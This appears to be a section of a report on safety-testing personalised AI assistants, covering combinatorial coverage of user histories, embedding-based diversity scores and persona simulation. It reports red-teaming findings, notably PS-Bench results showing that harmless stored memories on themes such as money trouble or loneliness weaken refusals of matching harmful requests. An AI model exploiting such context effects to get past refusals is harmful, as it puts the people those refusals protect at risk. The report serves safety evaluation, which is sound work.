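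An assistant's history fits this scheme less well because, in the 2012 design, each event happens exactly once, while users repeat themselves and many never mention a given subject. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) describes variants in which events may repeat or be absent. Repetition makes the count easy to inflate. A history that runs through events A to F three times in the same order contains all 120 ordered triples, because the first event of any triple appears in the first round, the second in the second round and the third in the last. One long conversation would then score 100%, although it gave the assistant very few chances to fail.

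A stricter rule would count an order only when it ends in a request whose reply the judge checks, and would use only the latest occurrence of each event before that request. In the example, the tester would need every order of two earlier events followed by F, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 sequences. Two histories cover them all. One has A to E in any order, then F, and the other has the same five events in reverse order, then F. Covering every order of three earlier events takes eight histories, using NIST's array for five events. Eight histories are few enough to repeat for several kinds of request.

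Order and attribute values can also interact. Kuhn (2023) discusses tests that cover combinations of values one after another in a series, and Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage*, treat measures of this coverage as a way to find faults and vulnerabilities. For an assistant, each step in the series could be a session with the same user. The six history features in the running example have 240 pairs of values, so there are 240 × 240 = 57,600 ways for one pair to follow another.

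### PS-Bench: which histories weaken which refusals

The clearest evidence that combinations matter for assistants with memory comes from PS-Bench, which Guo and colleagues used to show that harmless memories can weaken a refusal. The benchmark has ten users with 272 everyday conversations between them, and 750 harmful requests in eight categories. Privacy has 50 requests, while hate speech, self-harm, medical, financial, abuse, unethical behaviour and sexual content have 100 each. The team ran the requests on five language models, first without any memory and then with each of five memory systems, which supplied three memories per request. An automatic judge labelled the replies and agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160.

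The average attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, rose in all 25 pairings of model and memory system. The smallest relative rise was 15.8%, for GPT-4o-mini with the memory system Mem0 (from 23.1% to 26.8%, or about 4 percentage points). The largest was 243.7%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent (from 9.0% to 30.9%, or about 22 percentage points). The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer assistants may behave differently.

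In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the theme of the histories. For each of five themes (irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness), they wrote five harmless conversations for each of two users, 50 in all, and then sent the same harmful requests. Each theme raised the failure rate mainly in the harm categories that matched it, while rates in the other categories stayed about level or fell. For example, a history of money trouble would mostly weaken refusals of financial requests.

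This pattern barely shows in the overall average, which for GPT-4o with LDAgent was 28.6% with the original histories and 29.2% with the added themes. A tester who checked themes and harm categories separately could easily conclude that themes made no difference, so the result supports counting pairs of theme and harm.

A coverage count shows a weakness in the evidence. The table below treats user, added theme and harm category as attributes with ten, five and eight values respectively.

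| Combination | Possible | Tried | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and theme | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| User and harm category | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Theme and harm category | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| All pairs | 170 | 130 | 76% |
| User, theme and harm category | 400 | 80 | 20% |

Counting "no added theme" as a sixth theme would raise pair coverage to 148 of 188 (79%) and triple coverage to 160 of 480 (33%).

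The team deliberately paired each theme with only two users, the ones whose established characters a language model rated as clashing least with it. This kept the histories believable, but part of the pattern in the results could come from those users' other memories. The chart also compares each result with that of the assistant that had no memory, so the differences it shows combine the general effect of memory with the effect of the theme.

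The benchmark's other 1,986 requests have a similar problem, because a model wrote each one to fit a particular user's life. The requests written for Deborah, who has lost close relatives and friends and leans heavily on the assistant, succeeded most often. With the model Qwen3-235B-A22B and the memory system MemOS, 40.8% of them succeeded, against 15.9% of those for Evan, whose conversations are mostly routine. The paper concludes that emotionally dependent users face more risk. But with GPT-4o-mini and no memory, 43% of Deborah's requests and 20% of Evan's succeeded, so hers were probably harder to refuse to begin with. Sending Deborah's requests to an assistant with Evan's history, and the reverse, would help to separate the two explanations.

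PS-Bench also holds fixed some features of the history that affect the results. Its main experiments always retrieve three memories. In another experiment, using GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent, the average success rate rose from 25.1% with one memory to 31.2% with ten. The benchmark does not vary the order of events, and it sends every harmful request on its own.

### How much a reduced suite misses

A researcher has to run the complete set of combinations to find out how many failures a smaller set misses. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. They altered the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 versions of each picture and 20 of each question, or 400 combinations. They tested four models on all 400 combinations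 for 1,500 questions.

They then looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and under each of the 40 single alterations. Qwen2.5-VL failed 155 of 540 such questions (28.7%) under at least one joint condition, and Qwen3-VL failed 170 of 658 (25.8%). Yet the models failed only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the joint tests on these questions, so the failure rate across tests was low even though more than a quarter of the questions were affected. About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers reran them, so chance explains little of this result.

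Testing only the strongest version of each pair of alterations, 25 conditions in all, missed many of these failures. Of the questions that passed all 25, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed under another condition in the full set. For Qwen2.5-VL, more than half of these missed questions failed when the strongest picture alteration was combined with the second-strongest question alteration. A weaker typing error can cause a failure that a stronger one doesn't, because the two may fall on different letters. User attributes may behave in the same way. An assistant might respond well to a user with severe kidney disease, because the danger is obvious, but overlook a mild case.

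Pairwise covering arrays did worse than this simple approach. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of each alteration as four attributes, which have 121 pairs of values, and built 64 different arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair. They compared these with other ways to choose 25 tests for each question:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
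|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Conditions that most often broke the other three models | 80% | 80% |

The arrays had 100% pair coverage but missed more than two-fifths of the affected questions. They beat random choice, but even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than testing the strongest alterations first. Each array contains only 25 of the 400 complete combinations, and many failures seem to need a particular type and strength of both alterations. Pair coverage also depends on how the tester defines the attributes. If the tester treated the 20 picture versions as one attribute and the 20 question versions as another, instead of using four attributes, covering every pair would take all 400 tests.

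A similar result holds for harmful requests to language models. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) described requests by eight features, with 5,600 possible combinations, and used an evolutionary search that kept recombining the features of the most promising tests. Across this task and two in-car navigation systems, the method exposed on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing approaches. This kind of search finds failures well, but it concentrates on areas where it has already found them, so its failure count doesn't measure how much of the space remains untried.

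The 14% and 11% are no guide to what a suite of user profiles would miss. Unlike personal advice, visual question answering has answers that are mostly right or wrong, the alterations leave the meaning of the question unchanged, and the four models were small. A team could measure what such a suite misses for its own assistant on a small scale. Five attributes with four values each make 1,024 profiles, and 16 of these can cover all 160 pairs of values. The team could run two requests with every profile, which would take 2,048 conversations, about as many as the whole illustrative suite, and then check how many of the failures involved one of the 16. Repeating this with other requests would show whether covering pairs is enough or whether the assistant's failures tend to depend on three or four attributes at once.

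## Measuring variety with text embeddings

A tester can count combinations only after choosing the values that describe users and histories. Two simulated users who match on all ten attributes can still have very different conversations. For example, one might ask directly about painkillers, while the other mentions a headache halfway through a story about work. Text embeddings let a tester compare such conversations without listing values first.

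An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, that act as coordinates. Two questions about painkillers should therefore be close to each other and far from a question about mortgages. Testers usually measure the distance between two texts as a straight-line distance or a cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors (the lists of numbers). Cosine distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

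Texts with similar meanings can carry very different risks. "I take a blood thinner" and "I used to take a blood thinner" probably have similar embeddings, but the safe advice about painkillers is different. Embedding scores therefore measure how varied a test suite is, but not whether more varied suites find more kinds of failure.

### Choosing which text to embed

Embedding the profile text takes the least work, because the tester can do it before running any conversations. In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) chose 50 simulated users for each application by finding the profiles whose embeddings were closest to that of the application's description. For a chatbot that recommends beauty products, the chosen users included several salon workers and nail technicians. A safety tester should be wary of this method, because it favours people whose profiles mention the subject. Someone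 on blood thinners whose profile is mostly about gardening might never be chosen to test a medical chatbot.

Varied profiles also don't guarantee varied conversations. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, built sets of personas (short descriptions of imaginary people) in 14 ways and measured how much a model's answers varied when it adopted them. The spread of the personas was probably related to the spread of the answers, but only loosely. The correlation was 0.40 (90% interval −0.19 to 0.78) when the task was to think of unusual uses for objects, and 0.55 (0.12 to 0.81) on a set of open-ended questions.

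A different problem with embedding the whole conversation is that half of the text comes from the assistant. If a cautious assistant gives everyone the same long refusal, the conversations will have similar embeddings even when the users were very different. The same suite would then get a different variety score for each assistant. Embedding only the user's messages and the stored memories reduces this problem, although a simulated user's later messages still depend on the assistant's replies.

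A third option is to measure how the simulated users behave. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) had each simulated user fill in a questionnaire, then used the user's average answer on each theme, such as trust in institutions, as a coordinate. The scores used for text embeddings also apply to these coordinates, and a tester can tell what each coordinate means. But a user's answers to a questionnaire may not match what that user types when frightened or angry.

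### What long histories lose

Embedding models accept a limited amount of text, and many testers use models designed for single sentences. To embed a history of 40 sessions, they have to cut it, summarise it, or embed it in pieces and average the results. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write three self-introductions for each persona, kept the first 512 characters of each and averaged the three embeddings. That cutoff is reasonable for a short introduction, but 512 characters is fewer than 100 words, and cutting a long history there would remove everything the user disclosed later.

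Averaging message embeddings includes every message, but a rare one barely changes the result. Suppose, as an idealised example, that two histories have 40 messages each. The first is all small talk, and its messages all have the same embedding. The second is identical except that its last message discloses suicidal thoughts and has an embedding at right angles to the others. The cosine distance between the two last messages is 1, but between the averaged histories it is only about 0.0003. Averaging also discards the order of events, which can decide whether a reply is safe.

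A tester could instead embed short stretches of each history separately, or embed only the messages around a disclosure and the final request. There is little evidence about which method works best. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 diversity measures, but only on single sentences and simulated points, and leaves longer texts as an open question.

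Averaging helps when the tester repeats the same test. Xiao and colleagues attributed 83% of the variation in the language of self-introductions by MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, to differences between samples from the same persona. A tester who ran only one conversation per user would mistake much of that randomness for variety among users.

### Seven scores and two groups of users

Suppose a number from 0 to 10 records how openly a user talks about their health. One group of ten users has five at 0 and five at 10. Another group of ten is evenly spaced at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. In the formulas below, *x* is a test, *y* is any point in the space, *h* is a real person in a reference sample and *d* is distance.

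| Score | Formula | Five at each end | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | average of *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) over all pairs | 5.56 | 3.67 |
| Minimum pairwise distance | smallest *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) | 0 | 1 |
| Convex hull volume | size of the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every test (here, a length) | 10 | 9 |
| Share of the space within a radius | share of points *y* with a test within *r* (here, *r* = 1) | 20% | 100% |
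| Largest empty region | largest distance from any *y* to its nearest test | 5 | 0.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour coverage | share of people *h* with a test no further away than their *k*-th nearest fellow human (here, *k* = 1, with people at 1, 2, … 9) | 22% | 100% |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), explained below | 2 | 10 |

The group with five users at each end has 45 pairs, of which 25 are 10 apart and 20 are 0 apart, so its mean distance is 250 ÷ 45 = 5.56. Mean pairwise distance and hull volume both rank this group higher, even though it has no users between the two ends.

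The same thing happens with real persona descriptions. Moon and colleagues selected five personas from a large pool in different ways and measured how much of the pool lay within a fixed radius of at least one of the five. Five chosen to represent the pool covered 90.1% of it, five random ones covered 58.9%, and five chosen to be as far apart as possible covered 0.5%. The minimum distance between personas in that last set was twice that in the representative set (20.98 against 10.52), but its personas were unusual and had almost no others near them.

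Mean pairwise distance is popular because it is simple. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, use it with cosine distance, halved so that the score runs from 0 to 1. They warn that noisy or irrelevant text can also score as diverse. Su and colleagues advise against it altogether. They built series of datasets in which only one property increased: the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread across topics, or how different the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the rank correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half that on simulated points. The best measure, computed on a network linking the texts, averaged 0.88, and the Vendi score averaged 0.77.

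Minimum pairwise distance depends only on the two closest tests. One accidental duplicate among 2,000 conversations brings it to zero, and so does deliberately repeating a test to catch an occasional failure. It is useful for finding duplicates in a list of profiles but is a poor summary of a whole suite.

Convex hull volume depends on the outermost tests, so a few extreme users can produce a high value while the middle stays empty. It also fails in spaces with many dimensions. Fifty points span at most 49 dimensions, so their volume in a 384-dimensional embedding space is zero. Testers therefore compress the embeddings to a few dimensions first, and the result depends on the compression method. Convex hull volume came last in Su and colleagues' comparison.

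The share of the space within a chosen radius of a simulated user is closest to the everyday meaning of coverage, but the tester has to choose the radius and the boundaries of the space. Paglieri and colleagues estimate this share by scattering 10,000 random points and counting those within the radius of a simulated user. To set the radius for a suite of a given size, they generate evenly spread points, find the smallest radius at which these cover at least 99% of the space, and average that radius over 1,000 repetitions. In the ten-user example, a similar rule requiring full coverage would give a radius of 0.5, and the group at the two ends would cover 10% of the scale instead of 20%.

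The size of the largest empty region measures the worst gap in coverage, which a percentage can hide, but that region may not correspond to any real user. Paglieri and colleagues call this measure "dispersion", and a low value is good, while Moon and colleagues use the same word for minimum pairwise distance, where a high value is good. A test report should therefore give the formula as well as the name.

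Nearest-neighbour coverage counts only the parts of the embedding space where real people are. Xiao and colleagues draw a sphere around each person in a human sample, reaching to that person's *k*-th nearest neighbour in the sample, and count the spheres that contain at least one simulated user. The spheres are larger where people are sparse, so one simulated user can cover several unusual people who have little in common. Anyone missing from the sample has no sphere, so leaving them out of the tests does not lower the coverage score.

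*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduces a score that estimates how many completely different items a collection is equivalent to. The tester makes a table of the similarity between every pair of *n* tests, with 1 for identical tests and 0 for unrelated ones, and divides every entry by *n*. The λs in the formula are the eigenvalues of the resulting table, which add up to 1 and show how the collection divides into independent directions. If only users at the same point count as similar, the score is two for the group at the two ends and ten for the evenly spaced group.

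Friedman and Dieng show why the Vendi score can be better than an average. Of several models that design molecules, one ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score. It had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, but the clusters were so different from one another that the average stayed high.

The Vendi score has two weaknesses for safety testing. First, it gives little weight to small groups. If 1,960 of 2,000 conversations were identical small talk and the other 40 were identical conversations about suicide, the score would be 1.10, barely above the 1.00 for small talk alone, although those 40 might be the most important tests in the suite. Second, it depends heavily on the similarity measure. When Friedman and Dieng compared image captions by the words they shared, five human-written captions scored 4.88 out of a possible 5. Moon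 and colleagues used embeddings, and their most varied sets of about 50 answers scored 2.81. The tasks were different, but a score near 3 doesn't mean that a suite contains three kinds of conversation.

### Spanning the range of users or matching their frequencies

A tester can choose simulated users to match the real population or to span the whole range of users. Paglieri and colleagues argue for spanning the range, because they think rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures, and a sample that matches the population contains few such users. A tester who has spanned the range can also resample the users later to match any population.

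To produce such users, the team evolved a program that writes personas. A language model first wrote 50 questionnaires on subjects from climate anxiety to Viking warriors, each typically with two or three themes. For each questionnaire, a candidate program generated 25 personas, and a model answered as each of them. The team then scored the spread of the answers on six measures: the share of the space within a given radius of a persona, the volume of the personas' convex hull, the minimum and mean distances between personas, the size of the largest empty region, and how far their distribution was from even. Over 500 rounds, another model rewrote the programs and the search kept the best.

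These are results for the ten questionnaires that the search had not used:

| Source of personas | Space covered, 25 personas | Hull volume, 25 | Mean distance, 25 | Space covered, 100 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 82% | 0.36 | 2.72 | 59% |
| Nemotron Personas, a dataset based on US statistics | 73% | 0.24 | 2.56 | 31% |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 revised for diversity | 65% | 0.18 | 2.41 | 52% |
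| Concordia, which invents formative memories | 49% | 0.05 | 1.48 | 42% |
| A name and nothing else | 44% | 0.02 | 0.92 | 23% |

The evolved program also scored best on the measures of largest empty region and evenness. The published comparison leaves out minimum distance, which the team found to be the noisiest measure. Even personas that consisted only of a name covered 44% of the space, so a coverage figure means little without a crude baseline to compare it with.

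Coverage fell from 82% to 59% because the radius shrinks as the suite grows, which sets a stricter standard. The fall doesn't mean that 100 personas are less varied than 25, since the evolved program's hull volume nearly doubled, from 0.36 to 0.68. The drop for Nemotron is harder to explain. Its mean distance fell from 2.56 to 0.90, although a larger random sample from the same dataset should have about the same mean distance. Something besides the number of personas probably changed, so the figures for 100 personas are weaker evidence about that baseline.

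The evolved personas stayed realistic even though they spanned the range. Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas from each source with 1,000 real people on a standard personality questionnaire. The evolved personas covered 62.9% of the human range, compared with 51.5% for Nemotron. Of the evolved personas, 98% fell within the human range, and they matched the human frequencies more closely than any baseline did. The baselines probably did worse because language models tend to play agreeable, stereotypical people. In a simulated car crash, the baseline personas stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. A safety test with users like that would not show how an assistant responds to someone who is furious.

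Spanning the range is well justified for finding failures, because no reweighting can make up for people the tester left out, but less so for estimating how often failures happen. If one persona out of 25 represents 60% of real users, the estimated failure rate depends mostly on that persona's few conversations. Spanning also gets much harder as themes are added, because each one multiplies the number of combinations.

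### Varied profiles that behave alike

Xiao and colleagues call the tendency of simulated people to resemble one another "persona collapse". They described 1,144 personas by 26 attributes each and had eight language models play them while taking a 44-question personality test, responding to 131 moral dilemmas and introducing themselves. They compared the personality-test answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States. Nearest-neighbour coverage of the human sample ranged from 6% to 80%. One model, CoSER-Llama-8B, gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time.

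The models left out much of what was in the profiles. On average, 89% of the self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. A tester who embedded the profiles would have counted variety that did not appear in the conversation. Coverage rose only slowly as the team increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100. The eight models did not include the leading commercial systems, which may imitate people better.

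Coverage can also be high when the simulated people have collapsed onto a single line. In one of the team's illustrations, such a line winds through the human sample and its coverage is 0.89, because each sphere needs only one simulated person inside it to count as covered. Personas whose age, income, health and mood all worsened together would form such a line. They could be near most real users, yet the suite would contain no wealthy person in crisis and no cheerful person with kidney disease.

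Xiao and colleagues therefore add two checks. One is the Hopkins statistic, which shows whether the simulated people form clumps:

*H* = *P* ÷ (*P* + *Q*),

where *P* is the total distance from a set of random points to their nearest simulated person, and *Q* is the total distance from an equal number of simulated people to their nearest neighbours. People scattered at random give a value of about 0.5. In tight clusters, neighbours are very close, so *Q* is small and *H* approaches 1. The human sample scored 0.57, and seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.91.

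The other check estimates how many independent directions the people vary in. Along a line, doubling the radius around someone roughly doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples them, and in three dimensions it multiplies them by eight. With *r*₁ to *r*ₖ as the distances from one person to their *k* nearest neighbours, the estimate is

dimension = −1 ÷ [average of ln(*r*ᵢ ÷ *r*ₖ) for *i* = 1 to *k* − 1].

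The human sample had a dimension of 14.4. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage of any model, at 80%, but its dimension was only 7.3. MiniMax-M2-Her scored very well on the two extra checks, with an *H* of 0.50 and a dimension of 22.3, but it covered only 6% of the human sample. Its personas varied widely in ways that real people do not, so a tester needs coverage, *H* and dimension together.

A good result on one task also doesn't carry over to another. Of all the models' answers, CoSER-Llama-8B's clustered most on the personality test but had the highest dimension on the moral dilemmas. A team that tests health advice should therefore check how its simulated users behave in conversations about health.

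### How much the threshold decides

Changing only the distance threshold can move measured coverage from very poor to nearly complete. Lu and colleagues measured how well the harmful requests from POLARIS, their policy-based generator, covered those in existing benchmarks. They counted a benchmark request as covered if a POLARIS request lay within a set cosine distance of it. For SOS-Bench, which contains harmful requests about scientific subjects, coverage was 8.9% at a threshold of 0.4, 54.2% at 0.5 and 94.9% at 0.6.

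Changing the threshold affected measured coverage more than a deliberate effort to improve the tests. When Lu and colleagues steered POLARIS towards the scientific subjects in SOS-Bench, coverage rose by 8 points at a threshold of 0.4, 15 points at 0.5 and 3 points at 0.6. Before the steering, loosening the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 had added 45 points with no new tests. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, coverage was already 96.1% at 0.4, so a threshold that separates good test suites from bad ones on one benchmark may be useless on another.

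These percentages are not simple counts of requests. Many benchmarks contain clusters of near-copies, and covering one cluster would otherwise raise the score a great deal. Lu and colleagues give each benchmark request a weight:

weight of request *i* = *s*ᵢ ÷ (sum of all *s*),

where *s*ᵢ is the distance from the request to its 15th nearest neighbour in the same benchmark. Coverage is the total weight of the covered requests. To see the effect, imagine a benchmark in which 80 near-identical requests each have an *s* of 0.1 and 20 isolated ones each have an *s* of 0.8. The weights add up to 8 for the cluster and 16 for the isolated requests. A suite that covers only the cluster would score 80% in a simple count but 33% with weights.

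Density weighting suits safety testing because unusual cases matter. But it also gives the most weight to requests that are isolated because they are garbled or off the subject, so someone should read the requests with the highest weights. The choice of the 15th neighbour seems to matter little. Lu and colleagues tried every number from 1 to 30, and the scores hardly changed except on one small benchmark.

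They also calculated novelty, the weighted share of POLARIS's own requests that no request in the benchmark covers. Against SOS-Bench, novelty was 99.1% at a threshold of 0.4 and 62.9% at 0.6. A higher threshold is looser, so it raises coverage and lowers novelty. A team could make both look good by choosing a different threshold for each.

### What to fix before measuring

The tester should first choose the embedding model, the exact text to embed and the rule for shortening that text. Su and colleagues tested whether mean pairwise distance tracked the number of topics and how evenly they were spread. It tracked both poorly with one embedding model and reasonably well with another. With a third, it tracked evenness well but the number of topics poorly. An embedding model trained to recognise writing style could not measure variety of meaning at all. Distances from different models are not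 comparable, so a team that changes its model has to recalculate its old results.

The threshold should come from people's judgements of what counts as the same test. Two people could read 200 pairs of conversations at various distances and mark the pairs that test the same thing. Before calculating any coverage, the team would pick the largest distance at which nearly all pairs were marked as the same test. Reporting coverage at slightly lower and higher thresholds would show readers how much it depends on the choice.

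The choice of reference set determines which users the measurement takes into account. Xiao and colleagues drew their human sample entirely from the United States, while their personas came from many countries. For a personalised assistant, the best reference is probably a recent sample of real conversations, with a stated date, languages and rules for removing private details. The team should not replace this sample after seeing which parts of it the test suite has missed.

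Suite size can matter as much as any of these. Suppose that test users come from exactly the same population as a reference sample of *N* people. A suite of *m* users then has an expected nearest-neighbour coverage of about

1 − [*N* ÷ (*N* + *m*)]^*k*.

With 2,000 people in the reference sample and *k* = 5, 50 perfectly representative users would cover only about 12% of the sample, and 2,000 would cover about 97%. So 50 profiles may score low even if the team chose them well. To compare a suite of 2,000 conversations with one of 500, the team should draw several random samples of 500 from the larger suite and average their scores.

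## Whether varied test conversations find varied failures

Testers usually raise a suite's semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, because they expect varied conversations to expose varied failures. Their goal is *risk diversity*, the range of failure modes the conversations can expose. A suite can be high in one and low in the other, and results from the few studies that compare them are mixed.

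### A varied suite with one failure mode

A test suite could simulate 100 users who each have a different hobby, with the assistant's stored memories recording that every one of them takes a blood thinner. Each user chats about the hobby, mentions feeling sore and asks what to take. If the assistant ignores the memory and suggests ibuprofen every time, all 100 failures are examples of the same failure mode.

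A second suite has five conversations. Every user asks, "What can I take for this headache?", and the histories are identical except for one fact:

| Fact in the history | Safe reply, simplified |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | An ordinary dose of ibuprofen or paracetamol |
| Takes a blood thinner | Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin |
| Has already taken the day's maximum dose of paracetamol | No more paracetamol today |
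| Hit their head this morning | Get medical help promptly |
| Has taken painkillers on most days for three months | The painkillers may be causing the headaches, so see a doctor |

The assistant could fail in a different way on each of the last four, so these five conversations can expose at least four failure modes.

Suppose any two hobby conversations are a cosine distance of 0.6 apart and any two headache conversations are 0.02 apart (both figures are invented). The hobby suite's mean distance is then 30 times the headache suite's, and its Vendi score is 30, compared with 1.1 for the headache suite. The difference in size doesn't explain this. Running each headache conversation 20 times would bring that suite to 100 conversations and leave its Vendi score at 1.1.

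Adding varied but harmless conversations can also raise the score while making a suite worse. Suppose all 2,000 conversations in the running example are about health, with a mean distance of 0.3. The tester replaces 500 of them with harmless chats, each on an unrelated subject and 0.6 from every other conversation. The mean distance rises to about 0.43, although the suite has lost a quarter of its health tests.

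A real weakness can also affect several subjects, as in the hobby example. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of memory, includes a user whose headaches clear up with strong coffee, one whose uncle takes breaks from a blood-pressure drug, and one who is still tired on thyroid medication. A tester could trace several of its health cases to one weakness, the assistant's reuse of past advice without checking the person's present condition. The benchmark lists them as separate types of risk, so here too the number of failure modes depends on the counting rule.

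### What embeddings register

The distance of 0.02 in the headache example may even be too large. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested an embedding model on 8,327 short texts, each with two variants. One was a near-copy with a single fact changed, and the other was a rewrite in a different style that kept every fact. The model placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. The near-copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 to the originals, compared with 0.827 for the rewrites.

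The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which widened the gap. But near-copies were still closer on average in the quarter of cases where length increased least. Adeola then trained the model specifically to prioritize facts, and it still ranked the faithful rewrite closer in only 29% of cases. This was one small model, and larger ones may do better.

Embedding models differ in their blind spots. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that they often overlook numbers. They did best on numbers such as 0.5, with an accuracy of 0.62, and did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. Their handling of negation varies more. According to *When Claims Evolve* (2025), models trained mainly to recognise whether one sentence follows from another react strongly to negation, so a tester should check how the chosen model handles it.

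Assistants do sometimes fail to account for a single fact about the user that changes the right answer. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 language models on paired questions in which a change to the patient's details alters whether a medication rule applies. Average accuracy was 63.6% on ordinary questions about a fixed patient and 45.1% on the paired ones. The models got both questions in a pair right only 20% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48.3% of the time.

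One rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. A model asked about a patient with a clearance of 52 first worked out that no drug on the list needed a lower dose, then answered tramadol anyway. In general, the models were better at applying a warning (57.7%) than at dropping one that no longer applied (37.1%). A suite therefore needs both members of each pair, although the second adds almost nothing to an embedding score.

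Similar cases occur in ordinary use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations from four countries in the Global South, reports 18 cases of unsafe advice about medication or doses. In one, ChatGPT gave a pregnant user specific doses without suggesting she consult a health professional. The same conversation with a user who was not pregnant might have had almost the same embedding.

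### The case for diversity, from image classifiers

The strongest evidence that diversity helps comes from tests of programs that recognise images. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared the diversity of many sets of test images with the number of distinct faults that each set revealed. Their main measure was geometric diversity:

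*G*(*S*) = det(*V* × *V*ᵀ),

where *V* is a table with one row of image features for each test and det is the determinant. The result is the square of the volume that the rows span. For two tests whose vectors have length 1, it equals 1 − cos²*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between them. That gives 1 at right angles, 0.75 at 60 degrees, 0.03 at 10 degrees and 0 for identical tests.

One duplicate therefore brings the score to zero, and so does having more tests than features. With 384-number embeddings, a suite of 2,000 conversations would score zero however varied it was, so a tester would have to score smaller samples from it.

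Faults in a neural network can't be traced to a line of code, so the team estimated them by grouping similar mistakes. They collected the images that each network misclassified and described each image by 512 features from VGG-16, an image-recognition network, plus its true and predicted labels. They compressed these descriptions and ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and sets isolated points aside. They counted each cluster as one fault, which gave 85 to 187 faults per network.

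To check whether the clusters were meaningful, the team retrained two of the networks on 85% of the images in each of the ten largest clusters, one cluster at a time. The retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that cluster right, but only 28% and 30% of those in other clusters. Mistakes in the same cluster therefore seem to share a cause to a considerable extent.

In the main experiment, the team drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, for six pairings of network and image collection. They calculated the Spearman rank correlation between geometric diversity and faults, which is 1 if both measures rank the sets in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in all 30 configurations. In preliminary experiments, diversity had no significant correlation with the share of images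 misclassified, so more diverse sets revealed more kinds of mistake without containing more mistakes, as a safety tester would hope.

The link was modest. In four of the six pairings, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, so diversity accounted for roughly 6% to 15% of the variation in rank. It is also surprising that all 30 configurations reached significance. With 60 sets, a true correlation of 0.31 would fall short of significance about a third of the time, so around ten of the 30 should have done so. The direction of the link is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than 30 significant results out of 30 would suggest.

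The team later used geometric diversity to choose tests. In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) searched for sets of images that scored well on both diversity and the network's uncertainty about each image. DeepGD revealed more faults than nine existing methods, beating the second-best by up to 4 percentage points. Because it uses both scores, the gain doesn't show that diversity alone helps.

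These results may not carry over to conversations, for several reasons. First, the team used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to define faults, so mistakes that looked different were more likely to count as different faults. They checked for one form of this problem by testing whether sets that covered more clusters of images in general also covered more faults. They found no positive link in the two pairings they checked, which is reassuring, but both measures still use the same features to judge what counts as different.

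Second, the safe answer to a question about ibuprofen depends on the user, whereas the correct label for a picture of a truck is the same for everyone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues worked only with images and say that text needs its own experiments.

### Tests of language-model applications

Some results with language models also favour diversity. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon and Feldt (2025) chose new tests partly by how much their text differed from that of earlier tests, and found failures with less testing. However, they measured difference by comparing strings instead of embeddings, and finding failures sooner does not necessarily mean finding more failure modes.

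*Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025) describes AI testers that played nine personas while trying out software. Only about 12% of the bugs turned up for more than one persona, but the personas had different jobs. The security testers found most of the security holes, while the accessibility and design testers found most of the problems with navigation and error messages. The team varied the kind of risk each tester looked for, which is more direct than varying the subject of conversation.

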